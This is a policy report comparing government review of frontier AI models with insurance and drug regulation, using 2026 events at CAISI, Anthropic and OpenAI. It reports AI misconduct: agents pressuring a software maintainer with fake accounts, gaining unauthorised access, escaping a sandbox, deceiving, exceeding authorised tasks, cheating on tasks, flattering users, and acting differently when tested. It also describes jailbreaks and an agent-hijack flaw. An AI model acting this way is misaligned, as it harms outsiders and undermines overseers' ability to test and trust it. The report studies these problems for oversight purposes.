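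By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements. But the agreements also cover models already on the market, and NIST does not report how many of the evaluations took place before release or how many days testers had with any model. Without those two figures, outsiders cannot compare CAISI's speed with an insurance department's.

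Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Testers learn little from this about how hard the safeguards are to bypass, which was what mattered in June 2026.

The clearest published fixes from government review date from 2025. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of the session about half the time. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. CAISI found the flaws while testing the released version, though early access had helped it learn how the system worked.

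Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case closer to fixing faults before launch. American and British government testers attacked successive versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released. One attack led Anthropic to restructure the filters instead of fixing a single flaw. Both accounts come from companies that chose what to publish, so they show that testing can find serious faults but not how often it does.

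CAISI has little money for this work. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025, with more than 100 technical staff. By that December, it had tested over 30 models. NIST's May announcement doesn't include a staff figure for CAISI. Evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, so its headcount alone would understate its capacity.

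Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, thinks the shortage of expertise explains much of what happened next. He told Politico, in remarks reprinted by PYMNTS, that there was "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work" and called the resulting approvals "opaque" and "almost vibes-based."

### Anthropic's models come off the market

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On June 9 it released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of a later model, Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

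Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause before the release and had failed to persuade it. The government then seems to have learned, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and to have feared that unapproved users could use Fable's hacking abilities.

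Two accounts differ on what had to happen before the models could return. The official told Axios that they should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. But Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, reports that the department lifted the controls in late June after talks that led Anthropic to add cybersecurity safeguards. The difference matters to any developer trying to avoid the same order, because Anthropic could shorten the wait if the problem was its model but could do little if the problem was the government's own security.

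The models returned on July 1. The Commerce Department issued its order within three days of launch, much faster than a Texas insurance commissioner, who must hold a hearing first and needs about 65 days to stop a rate already in use.

Transformer accepts that the government may need a power to block dangerous models, but calls this use of it arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The Defense Department had also already been fighting in court since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk." Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is strongly critical, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Because the government published no reasons, it is hard to tell whether it was acting on security grounds or continuing that dispute.

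### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, officials acted on an OpenAI model, this time before its public launch. On June 24, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. News emerged the next day that two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science policy, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

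OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26 but launched a limited preview that day instead. Accounts of the government's role in choosing customers differ slightly. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, whereas OpenAI's announcement referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government." Under OpenAI's description, officials might only have received a list.

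CAISI did the additional testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced the launch that night. The public got the model on July 9, 13 days late. Altman had told employees to expect a delay of a couple of weeks, so OpenAI could plan around it, as insurers can when a department's review times are predictable.

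Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. They could have been fixes for serious flaws or adjustments to the launch schedule. Until OpenAI or the government publishes more, the case is poor evidence either that the review made GPT-5.6 safer or that it was a formality.

At the illustrative $10 million a day used earlier, the 13-day delay cost $130 million. If there was a 1 percent chance of a serious defect and a 50 percent chance that the review would catch it, the delay was worth its cost only if catching the defect would prevent at least $26 billion of harm. Some partners were already using the model, so the true cost of waiting and the break-even figure were probably lower.

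Altman told CNBC that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick." The review of GPT-5.6 was reasonably quick, but it seems to have been less understandable. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives had told reporters on June 26 that the voluntary framework promised in the president's June order did not yet exist. The company said it was cooperating because this was the surest route to a wider release. It also said it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026).

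### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by August 1, as Executive Order 14409 required, but declined to publish it. The order classifies the hacking benchmarks and threshold, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that the government had no reason to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

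Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people the White House briefed on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Various officials would take part, and no single office would be in charge.

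The framework excludes all open models, however capable. This is odd, because a hold before release is most useful when the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. One argument for the exclusion is that holding American open models would do nothing about Chinese ones. Another is that an open model well behind the frontier may add little danger, though that would justify excluding only the less capable models.

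Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing these versions gives more relevant results, because findings from an early version may not hold after further training, but it leaves less time to act on the results. A developer that submits a nearly finished model on day 10 and hears about a serious flaw on day 35 has five days to repair it before a launch on day 40, and the government then has to decide whether to test the repair.

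The White House left smaller companies and developers of open models out of most of the briefings. Semafor reports that some in the industry worry these firms may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the review framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy favours the biggest labs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the effort, had already complained that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

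The government has a fair reason to hide the hacking threshold, since a developer could train a model to score just below it. The case for hiding the review procedure is much weaker. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long a review lasts and how a company can contest the result, and still reveal nothing about the tests.

### Voluntary review or a licence

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single step created one. He says the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. Conner made the same argument in Lawfare, so the two best-known statements of it come from one person.

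Others reached the same conclusion independently, though. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. In it, the writer recalls predicting, when the president signed the order, that its voluntary program would become an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

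The White House denies that it gives companies permission to release models. When Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6 in another *Scoop* (2026), an official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies." The official noted that the June order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt, which supports the White House's denial, at least as to formal permission.

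The administration used export controls that already existed in law. A company that has just watched a competitor lose two products has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary delay, much as insurers often wait for approval that their state does not require. The threat of export controls may not have been OpenAI's only reason, though. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models were taken down.

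The best test is what happens when a developer refuses. Anthropic is the only reported example so far. It launched against officials' wishes and lost both models within three days. This case supports the critics more than the White House, but it rests on an anonymous official's account. A newly discovered jailbreak could also have led to the same order even if nobody had asked for a pause.

It is unclear who made either decision. White House offices made the request to OpenAI, CAISI ran the tests, and the Commerce Secretary wanted other agencies to approve. Commerce issued the order against Anthropic. The public has seen no test result or threshold behind either decision. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that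 soon became a practical problem.

### Which government tests first

On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the same White House cybersecurity office that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as securing American systems before partners saw the models. An official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out."

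Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had not given Mythos 5.1 to the British institute and was offering the model only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government on wider access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The arrangement lasted only a few weeks, but it shows how quickly a second reviewer can be made to wait. Suppose American testers need 30 days and British testers need 14. If they work at the same time, both finish by day 30. If the British have to wait for the Americans to finish, they need until day 44, and a launch on day 35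 leaves them only five days to test before release.

Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to British users, so the immediate harm to Britain was lack of access rather than exposure to an untested model. The harm to safety is harder to see. The British and American institutes had both found ways through Anthropic's filters in 2025, and one team might catch a flaw that the other misses.

### System cards that arrived after the model

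Until 2026, AI developers could publish their test results whenever they liked, and several large developers did so weeks after launch. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025, and its system card on February 25. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and a short model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and dated its model card August 20.

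Two of these companies could argue that the real launch had not happened yet. OpenAI first limited deep research to its most expensive subscription and published the card as it extended access. Google had labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental." Both arguments would now be difficult to make under California's SB 53, which counts deployment from the day a third party can use a model.

Google's delay drew the strongest reaction. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it made at an international summit to be open about safety testing. Google told TIME that the UK institute received the model only after its public release. Outside experts therefore had neither Google's results nor the institute's findings when millions of people began using the model.

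The cards had little to do with the corrections developers made in that period. Within a week of Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, and that it sometimes gave its surname as "Hitler." xAI changed the model's instructions in mid-July, five weeks before it published the card. An earlier card would have helped only if xAI had tested for such behaviour and reported what it found.

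OpenAI had a similar experience that April, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. But it had no specific test for flattery and its other measures looked good, so it released the update. A reviewer who received those results on launch day, or a month before, would have seen the same reassuring numbers. The testers' concerns would have been more useful, but a developer has little reason to include such a vague worry in a filing unless the rule requires it.

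### A launch that OpenAI stopped itself

The only frontier model in these cases that never reached the public was stopped by its developer. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the release, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

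Officials had asked for the GPT-5.6 delay, and the public never learned what was wrong. In this case, OpenAI made the decision and gave a general reason. Its testers had also looked for deception. The government might have missed this, because a model could easily pass the government's hacking benchmarks and still deceive its users.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model does not show that developers can be left to review themselves. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have changed either. It also had another model nearly ready, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, so it lost weeks of sales rather than a whole product generation. A developer with no successor ready and a rival about to launch would lose much more money by making the same decision.

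## Where the insurance evidence applies to AI and where it does not

The insurance evidence is a better guide to how a review of AI models would run than to how much good it would do. Any office that reviews products can develop a queue, and any company may ask for permission the law doesn't require. But insurance regulators judge prices using plenty of claims data, and they can often order a refund if a price turns out to be too high. An AI reviewer has to judge claims about safety with few past disasters to learn from, and may be unable to undo a mistake.

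| Feature | Insurance rates | Frontier AI models | Effect on the choice of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of filings | About 10,200 a year for car insurance alone | A few dozen major releases | Makes it practical to read every filing before launch |
| What the reviewer judges | A price | A claim that a model is safe enough | Favours earlier filing, because questions take longer to settle |
| How mistakes show up | In thousands of claims a year | Common faults within days, severe ones rarely | Favours later review for common faults and earlier review for severe ones |
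| Reversibility | Refunds | Developers can withdraw hosted models but cannot recall published weights | Favours review before launch mainly for published weights |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly customers | Often people who never used the model | Favours earlier review |

### Few models, harder questions

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. With so few models, a properly staffed reviewer could read every filing, which removes the best excuse for approving some unread.

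The drawback is that a small field supports only a few specialist teams, so losing one can stop the work. In July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had acted against real people during its cyber tests and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluation work could resume around October 1. If British law had required those tests for approval, the pause could have delayed launches for weeks or, under a deemer clause, allowed the models to launch untested.

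Safety claims are also harder to check than prices. A reviewer who doubts an 8 percent rate increase can redo the calculation. Anthropic's main conclusions about Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, did not rest on such a calculation. Anthropic explained in the system card that the model was too capable for many of its most objective tests, so it relied more on trends, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking," and on the impressions of staff who had used the model. It judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible."

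A reviewer can test such a judgment only by questioning the people who made it, which takes time. But a filing can also come too early. Late in its testing, Anthropic found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, so a filing made a month earlier might have contained the errors without the corrections.

### Mistakes, remedies and victims

Suppose an insurer has 100,000 policies and expects 5,000 claims a year. If claims run 10 percent above the forecast, it will have about 125 extra claims after three months, more than three times the usual random variation. The insurer and its regulator can soon see that the forecast was too low.

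Waiting for evidence from use works well for faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within days, but badly for a fault that might appear once, without warning, and kill thousands of people. Even if 30 models reached the public without causing such a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 9.5 percent per model. At that risk, 30 safe launches in a row would happen about one time in 20.

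Developers also miss some failures that appear in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. A reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have started about seven months after the event.

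AI models vary more in reversibility than most insurance rates do. In the earlier break-even example, publishing a model's weights instead of hosting the model raised the longest worthwhile hold from 2.5 days to 45 days.

A driver who pays too much can complain or change insurer, but people harmed by someone else's AI model have less protection. In the incident at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but the maintainer had not chosen to use the model and could not have avoided the risk by switching to a competitor.

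This strengthens the case for involving a regulator early. But the AISI incident and Anthropic's four cases all happened during cyber tests. Four of the five happened because a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. A rule that requires more testing before release could therefore expose more outsiders to harm unless it also requires the testing to be secure.

### What a passed test is worth

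Actuaries broadly agree on how to turn past claims into a price, even when they disagree about the forecast. By contrast, *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes evaluation practices for frontier models as largely unstandardised. A reviewer may therefore be unable to compare two developers' results for the same danger.

Outside testers often have too little time to fill the gap. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testers typically get days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer access can delay the launch, but it lets testers design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong, so they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

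An insurance price is the same in the filing as on the customer's bill, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use, so even a well-run test can mislead. AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that a Singapore laboratory found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

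The 96 percent figure measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, and it does not show how often this changed what the model did. The evidence on that is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative forum post, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent.
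- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was true.
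- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its audit transcripts. But the system card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

A reviewer therefore can't correct for the problem by marking every score down by a fixed amount. The more dangerous error is a false pass. Suppose 5 percent of models have a serious tendency to misbehave, and a test catches 80 percent of those and never flags a safe model. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 1 percent. If half the models that the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 3 percent. If nine in ten do, the chance is still 4.6 percent, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety. Repeating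 the test will not help if the models recognise it every time.

Tests of ability are more reliable when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that carries out a working cyberattack has shown that it can, whether or not it identified the setting as a test. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it might have held back.

Under an approval rule, a regulator must make a decision even when the tests are uninformative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. A regulator in the same position would have to refuse a model that might be safe or approve one without good evidence. If the regulator approved the model and stopped reviewing it after release, it could never check whether the model behaved as it had in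 the tests. Test awareness therefore strengthens the case for continuing review after release, even where a serious and irreversible danger also justifies review beforehand.

### Risk before release

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for widespread internal use on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, cites this gap of at least six weeks as an example of a risk that rules for external release may not address.

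Anthropic was worried enough about Claude Mythos Preview to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use. But Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while Anthropic was monitoring the model's use. In one incident, an early version escaped a restricted environment and posted about the exploit on public websites. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, Anthropic also used the model quite broadly, often with less frequent human interaction than earlier models.

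A rule that required results 30 days before the April announcement would have set the deadline at March 8, which was 12 days after internal use began. A rule tied to general public release would not have applied, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A filing due before internal use would have arrived in time, but it could not have included the behaviour that appeared afterwards, so an early filing needs an update once the developer has observed the model in use.

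The problem may grow if developers keep more of their strongest models private. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that some models are too dangerous to release. A filing rule triggered by release would not cover such a model, no matter how much the company used it. Some developers report on these models voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review process before internal use.

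California's law and the EU's Code both touch on internal use, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it. They suggest reporting how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. As an example of what outside access can achieve, they describe how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

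### The conditions behind drug approval

People who want governments to license AI models often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to test new drugs and can block their sale. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help this system work. The last column gives a judgment of how far frontier AI meets each one.

| Condition | How drugs meet it | How far frontier AI meets it |
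|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | A drug is a particular molecule | Partly: retraining or new tools can change a model's risks, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product |
| The regulator can identify the companies | A sponsor prepares each application | Mostly for the largest developers, less so for companies that modify their models |
| Tests measure known risks | Researchers know to look for harms such as liver damage and can estimate how common they are | Poorly for catastrophic risks |
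| The regulator can see that tests take place | The FDA follows trials on roughly the same schedule as the company | Poorly: developers decide much of what outsiders see |
| Companies cannot easily develop or sell products in secret | Health insurers pay for recognised treatments | Partly: computing providers can detect large training runs, but internal use and foreign development are harder to observe |
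| The industry and its professions support oversight | The number of companies is manageable, and doctors control prescriptions | Partly: there are few leading developers, but no comparable profession controls use |

Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and measuring the risk. Drug trials test large samples for well-defined harms, while AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers also tend to examine dangers people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which included a severe enough fall in house prices.

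If a regulator allows a product first and requires tests afterwards, the tests may remain unfinished for years. One study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator that accepts a promise of later testing needs a way to enforce it.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of AI approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that new drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before the regulators have learned enough.

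Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so they want to stay on good terms with the regulator who will judge their next product. AI developers also depend on their next model, so they could cooperate with a regulator even when it cannot stop the current one.

### Which insurance findings carry over

Insurance rates meet most of the same conditions more easily than AI models do. States license insurers, a rate is a clearly defined product, and claims soon show whether the forecast behind it was accurate. Administrative problems that arise even in insurance rate review are therefore likely to arise in AI review too.

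Queues are the clearest example, because they depend on workload and staffing rather than on the product. The length of the wait will differ for AI, but experts in frontier AI are probably even harder to replace than the experienced staff Nevada lost.

Insurers often wait for approval that their state does not require, because correcting thousands of bills is expensive. AI developers also have a reason to seek approval first, because withdrawing a model disrupts the businesses that rely on it. This helps explain why practice differs from the legal rules in both fields. For example, government review of AI models in the United States is officially voluntary, but it still delayed GPT-5.6. Legislators who choose file and use for AI may therefore get something closer to prior approval.

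The findings on compliance costs apply only partly to AI. As in insurance, a fixed filing cost would burden small companies most, but California and New York reserve their strictest duties for large developers, which could easily afford it. The insurance estimates probably also understate the total cost of AI review. Carpenter and Ezell find that the main cost of drug approval is the experiments rather than the agency's decision, and the same would probably be true of AI review. A shared electronic form, which helped insurers, would save less until developers also agree on how to run the tests.

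The insurance evidence on market entry also applies only partly to AI. New Jersey attracted car insurers by making it easier for them to leave, but the enormous cost of training limits the number of frontier AI developers far more than filing rules do. The evidence is more useful for predicting where companies will launch first. However, the half-year delay for telematics is a poor forecast of the delay for AI, because a developer can offer a hosted model in many countries at once.

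The findings on price suppression do not apply to AI, because an AI reviewer that judges safety does not set prices. The lack of a clear effect on average car insurance prices is no reason to think that reviewing AI models before release would achieve little. Competition may already have kept those prices close to cost, but it does much less to protect people harmed by a model they never chose to use.

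## Review designs that inform regulators without empty approvals or long queues

Since June 2026, AI companies, advocacy groups and members of Congress have published rival plans for reviewing frontier models. Under most of them, the government would see more than current rules require. The plans differ mainly on who decides whether a model can launch and what happens if the review isn't finished by the planned launch date. The table compares six designs, and a legislature could combine several of them.

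| Design | What the reviewer knows on launch day | Delay it adds | If the reviewer is late | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Full test results and answers to questions | The whole review, plus any queue | The model waits | A bottleneck, or political interference |
| Mandatory tests without a veto | Results of the government's own tests, if finished | Up to the deadline | The model launches untested | Reviewers miss models when they are busiest |
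| Filing at release, with power to suspend | Little, because the results have only just arrived | None | The model stays in use | Suspension comes too late |
| Longer review for larger changes | Full results for large changes, a short filing for the rest | Weeks for a few models, none for most | Depends on the default chosen for large changes | Developers present large changes as small ones |
| Reports on a calendar | Whatever the last report covered | None | The launch goes ahead | The report describes an older model |
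| Continuous access | Much of what the company's own safety staff know | None, unless someone finds a problem | The launch goes ahead | Capture, redaction or loss of access |

### Approval before release

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, proposes an AI version of prior approval. The reviewer would consult intelligence agencies, since classified information might change its conclusion. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models before the public did. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit.

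This design gives the reviewer the most information and the most power to use it, but developers and their customers must wait however long the review takes. Sexton acknowledges that agencies can take years and cites a sunscreen ingredient that Europe and Asia used long before the FDA approved it. He also warns that a president could use control over releases for reasons unrelated to safety. He sets no deadline for reviewers in the memo, and instead asks Congress to raise the budget of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

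Sexton's alternative is to license private auditors paid by the AI companies. This might reduce the White House's influence, but Sexton concedes that the auditors could approve models without real scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by the two House members behind June's draft bill, would also use private auditors, but without an approval step. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. If an auditor were worried but unsure that the danger was imminent, the launch could go ahead.

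### Mandatory tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing but leaves the launch decision to the developer. Congress would first give CAISI the staff and equipment it needs. CAISI would then test the most capable models before public release and recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it responded. Congress would set CAISI a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty.

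Khan (2026), who annotated the blueprint under the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks "mandatory" here nearly means "advisory". Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may make developers act on most findings, but Khan points out that neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan contrasts the plan with one from Anthropic, under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

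A published warning would still put more pressure on a developer than a private one would. Customers could read it, and a developer that ignored it would have trouble defending itself in court after an accident.

Khan's sharper criticism is that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest." If several developers file at once, CAISI will miss some deadlines, and those models will launch untested. This resembles an insurance deemer clause, but OpenAI's blueprint is better in one respect because it says liability rules should not provide blanket protection, whereas a regulator's silence in Florida can protect an insurer's rate for a year. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation, so developers that want government customers would have some reason to wait for CAISI even after the deadline.

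Khan suggests giving a late reviewer a limited extension instead of letting the model launch automatically. That would help if the review were nearly finished, but it would do little for a model that nobody has started testing.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws that cover the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the states before CAISI can run the tests, there may be a period with neither state rules nor working federal ones.

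### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The FDA's experience is the best evidence on whether deadlines make reviewers careless. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return the FDA accepted review deadlines. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, compared with 3 percent of other drugs.

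The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. The researchers published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed many too.

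The correction narrowed the gap but did not remove it. But those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few classification errors could change the result a lot. The two sides also seem to have sorted the drugs differently, since the corrected study put only 28 percent of approvals near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the official's "vast majority."

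*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up that used a longer period, shows clearly that deadlines changed when the FDA acted. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such surge before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

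The safety result is still disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the data, added other possible causes to the analysis and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also challenged the 2008 study in a letter. Even if the link is real, faster access to drugs could outweigh the harm, as Carpenter and colleagues note.

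Reviewers may also rush without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had more adverse effects, including deaths. In a Cato Institute brief, Cohen, Gurun and Li propose spreading approvals more evenly or re-examining some of those made in busy periods.

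The FDA had a strong reason to finish its reviews, because a delay kept the drug off the market and put the agency's fee income at risk. Under OpenAI's plan, a model would launch even if CAISI's review were late, so the greater risk is that the review never happens. More reviewers would help in both cases. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines," as Psychiatric Times reported.

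### Filing at release with a power to suspend

Another approach is file and use, with the regulator able to suspend a model already in use. The EU's AI Office has such a power.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a faster version for emergencies. Developers would publish their evaluation results when they released a model. Named senior officials could order an immediate halt to a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

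Under ARI's rule, the government would have had to go to court by the third day to keep the June order against Anthropic's models in force.

The weakness is that officials who first see a developer's results on launch day may need weeks to find a problem, and longer to prove it to a judge. How much this delay matters depends on when the harm occurs. A suspension after 20 days prevents about 95 percent of the damage from a fault that causes steady harm over a year, but none of the damage from a single attack in the first week.

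### Longer review for larger changes

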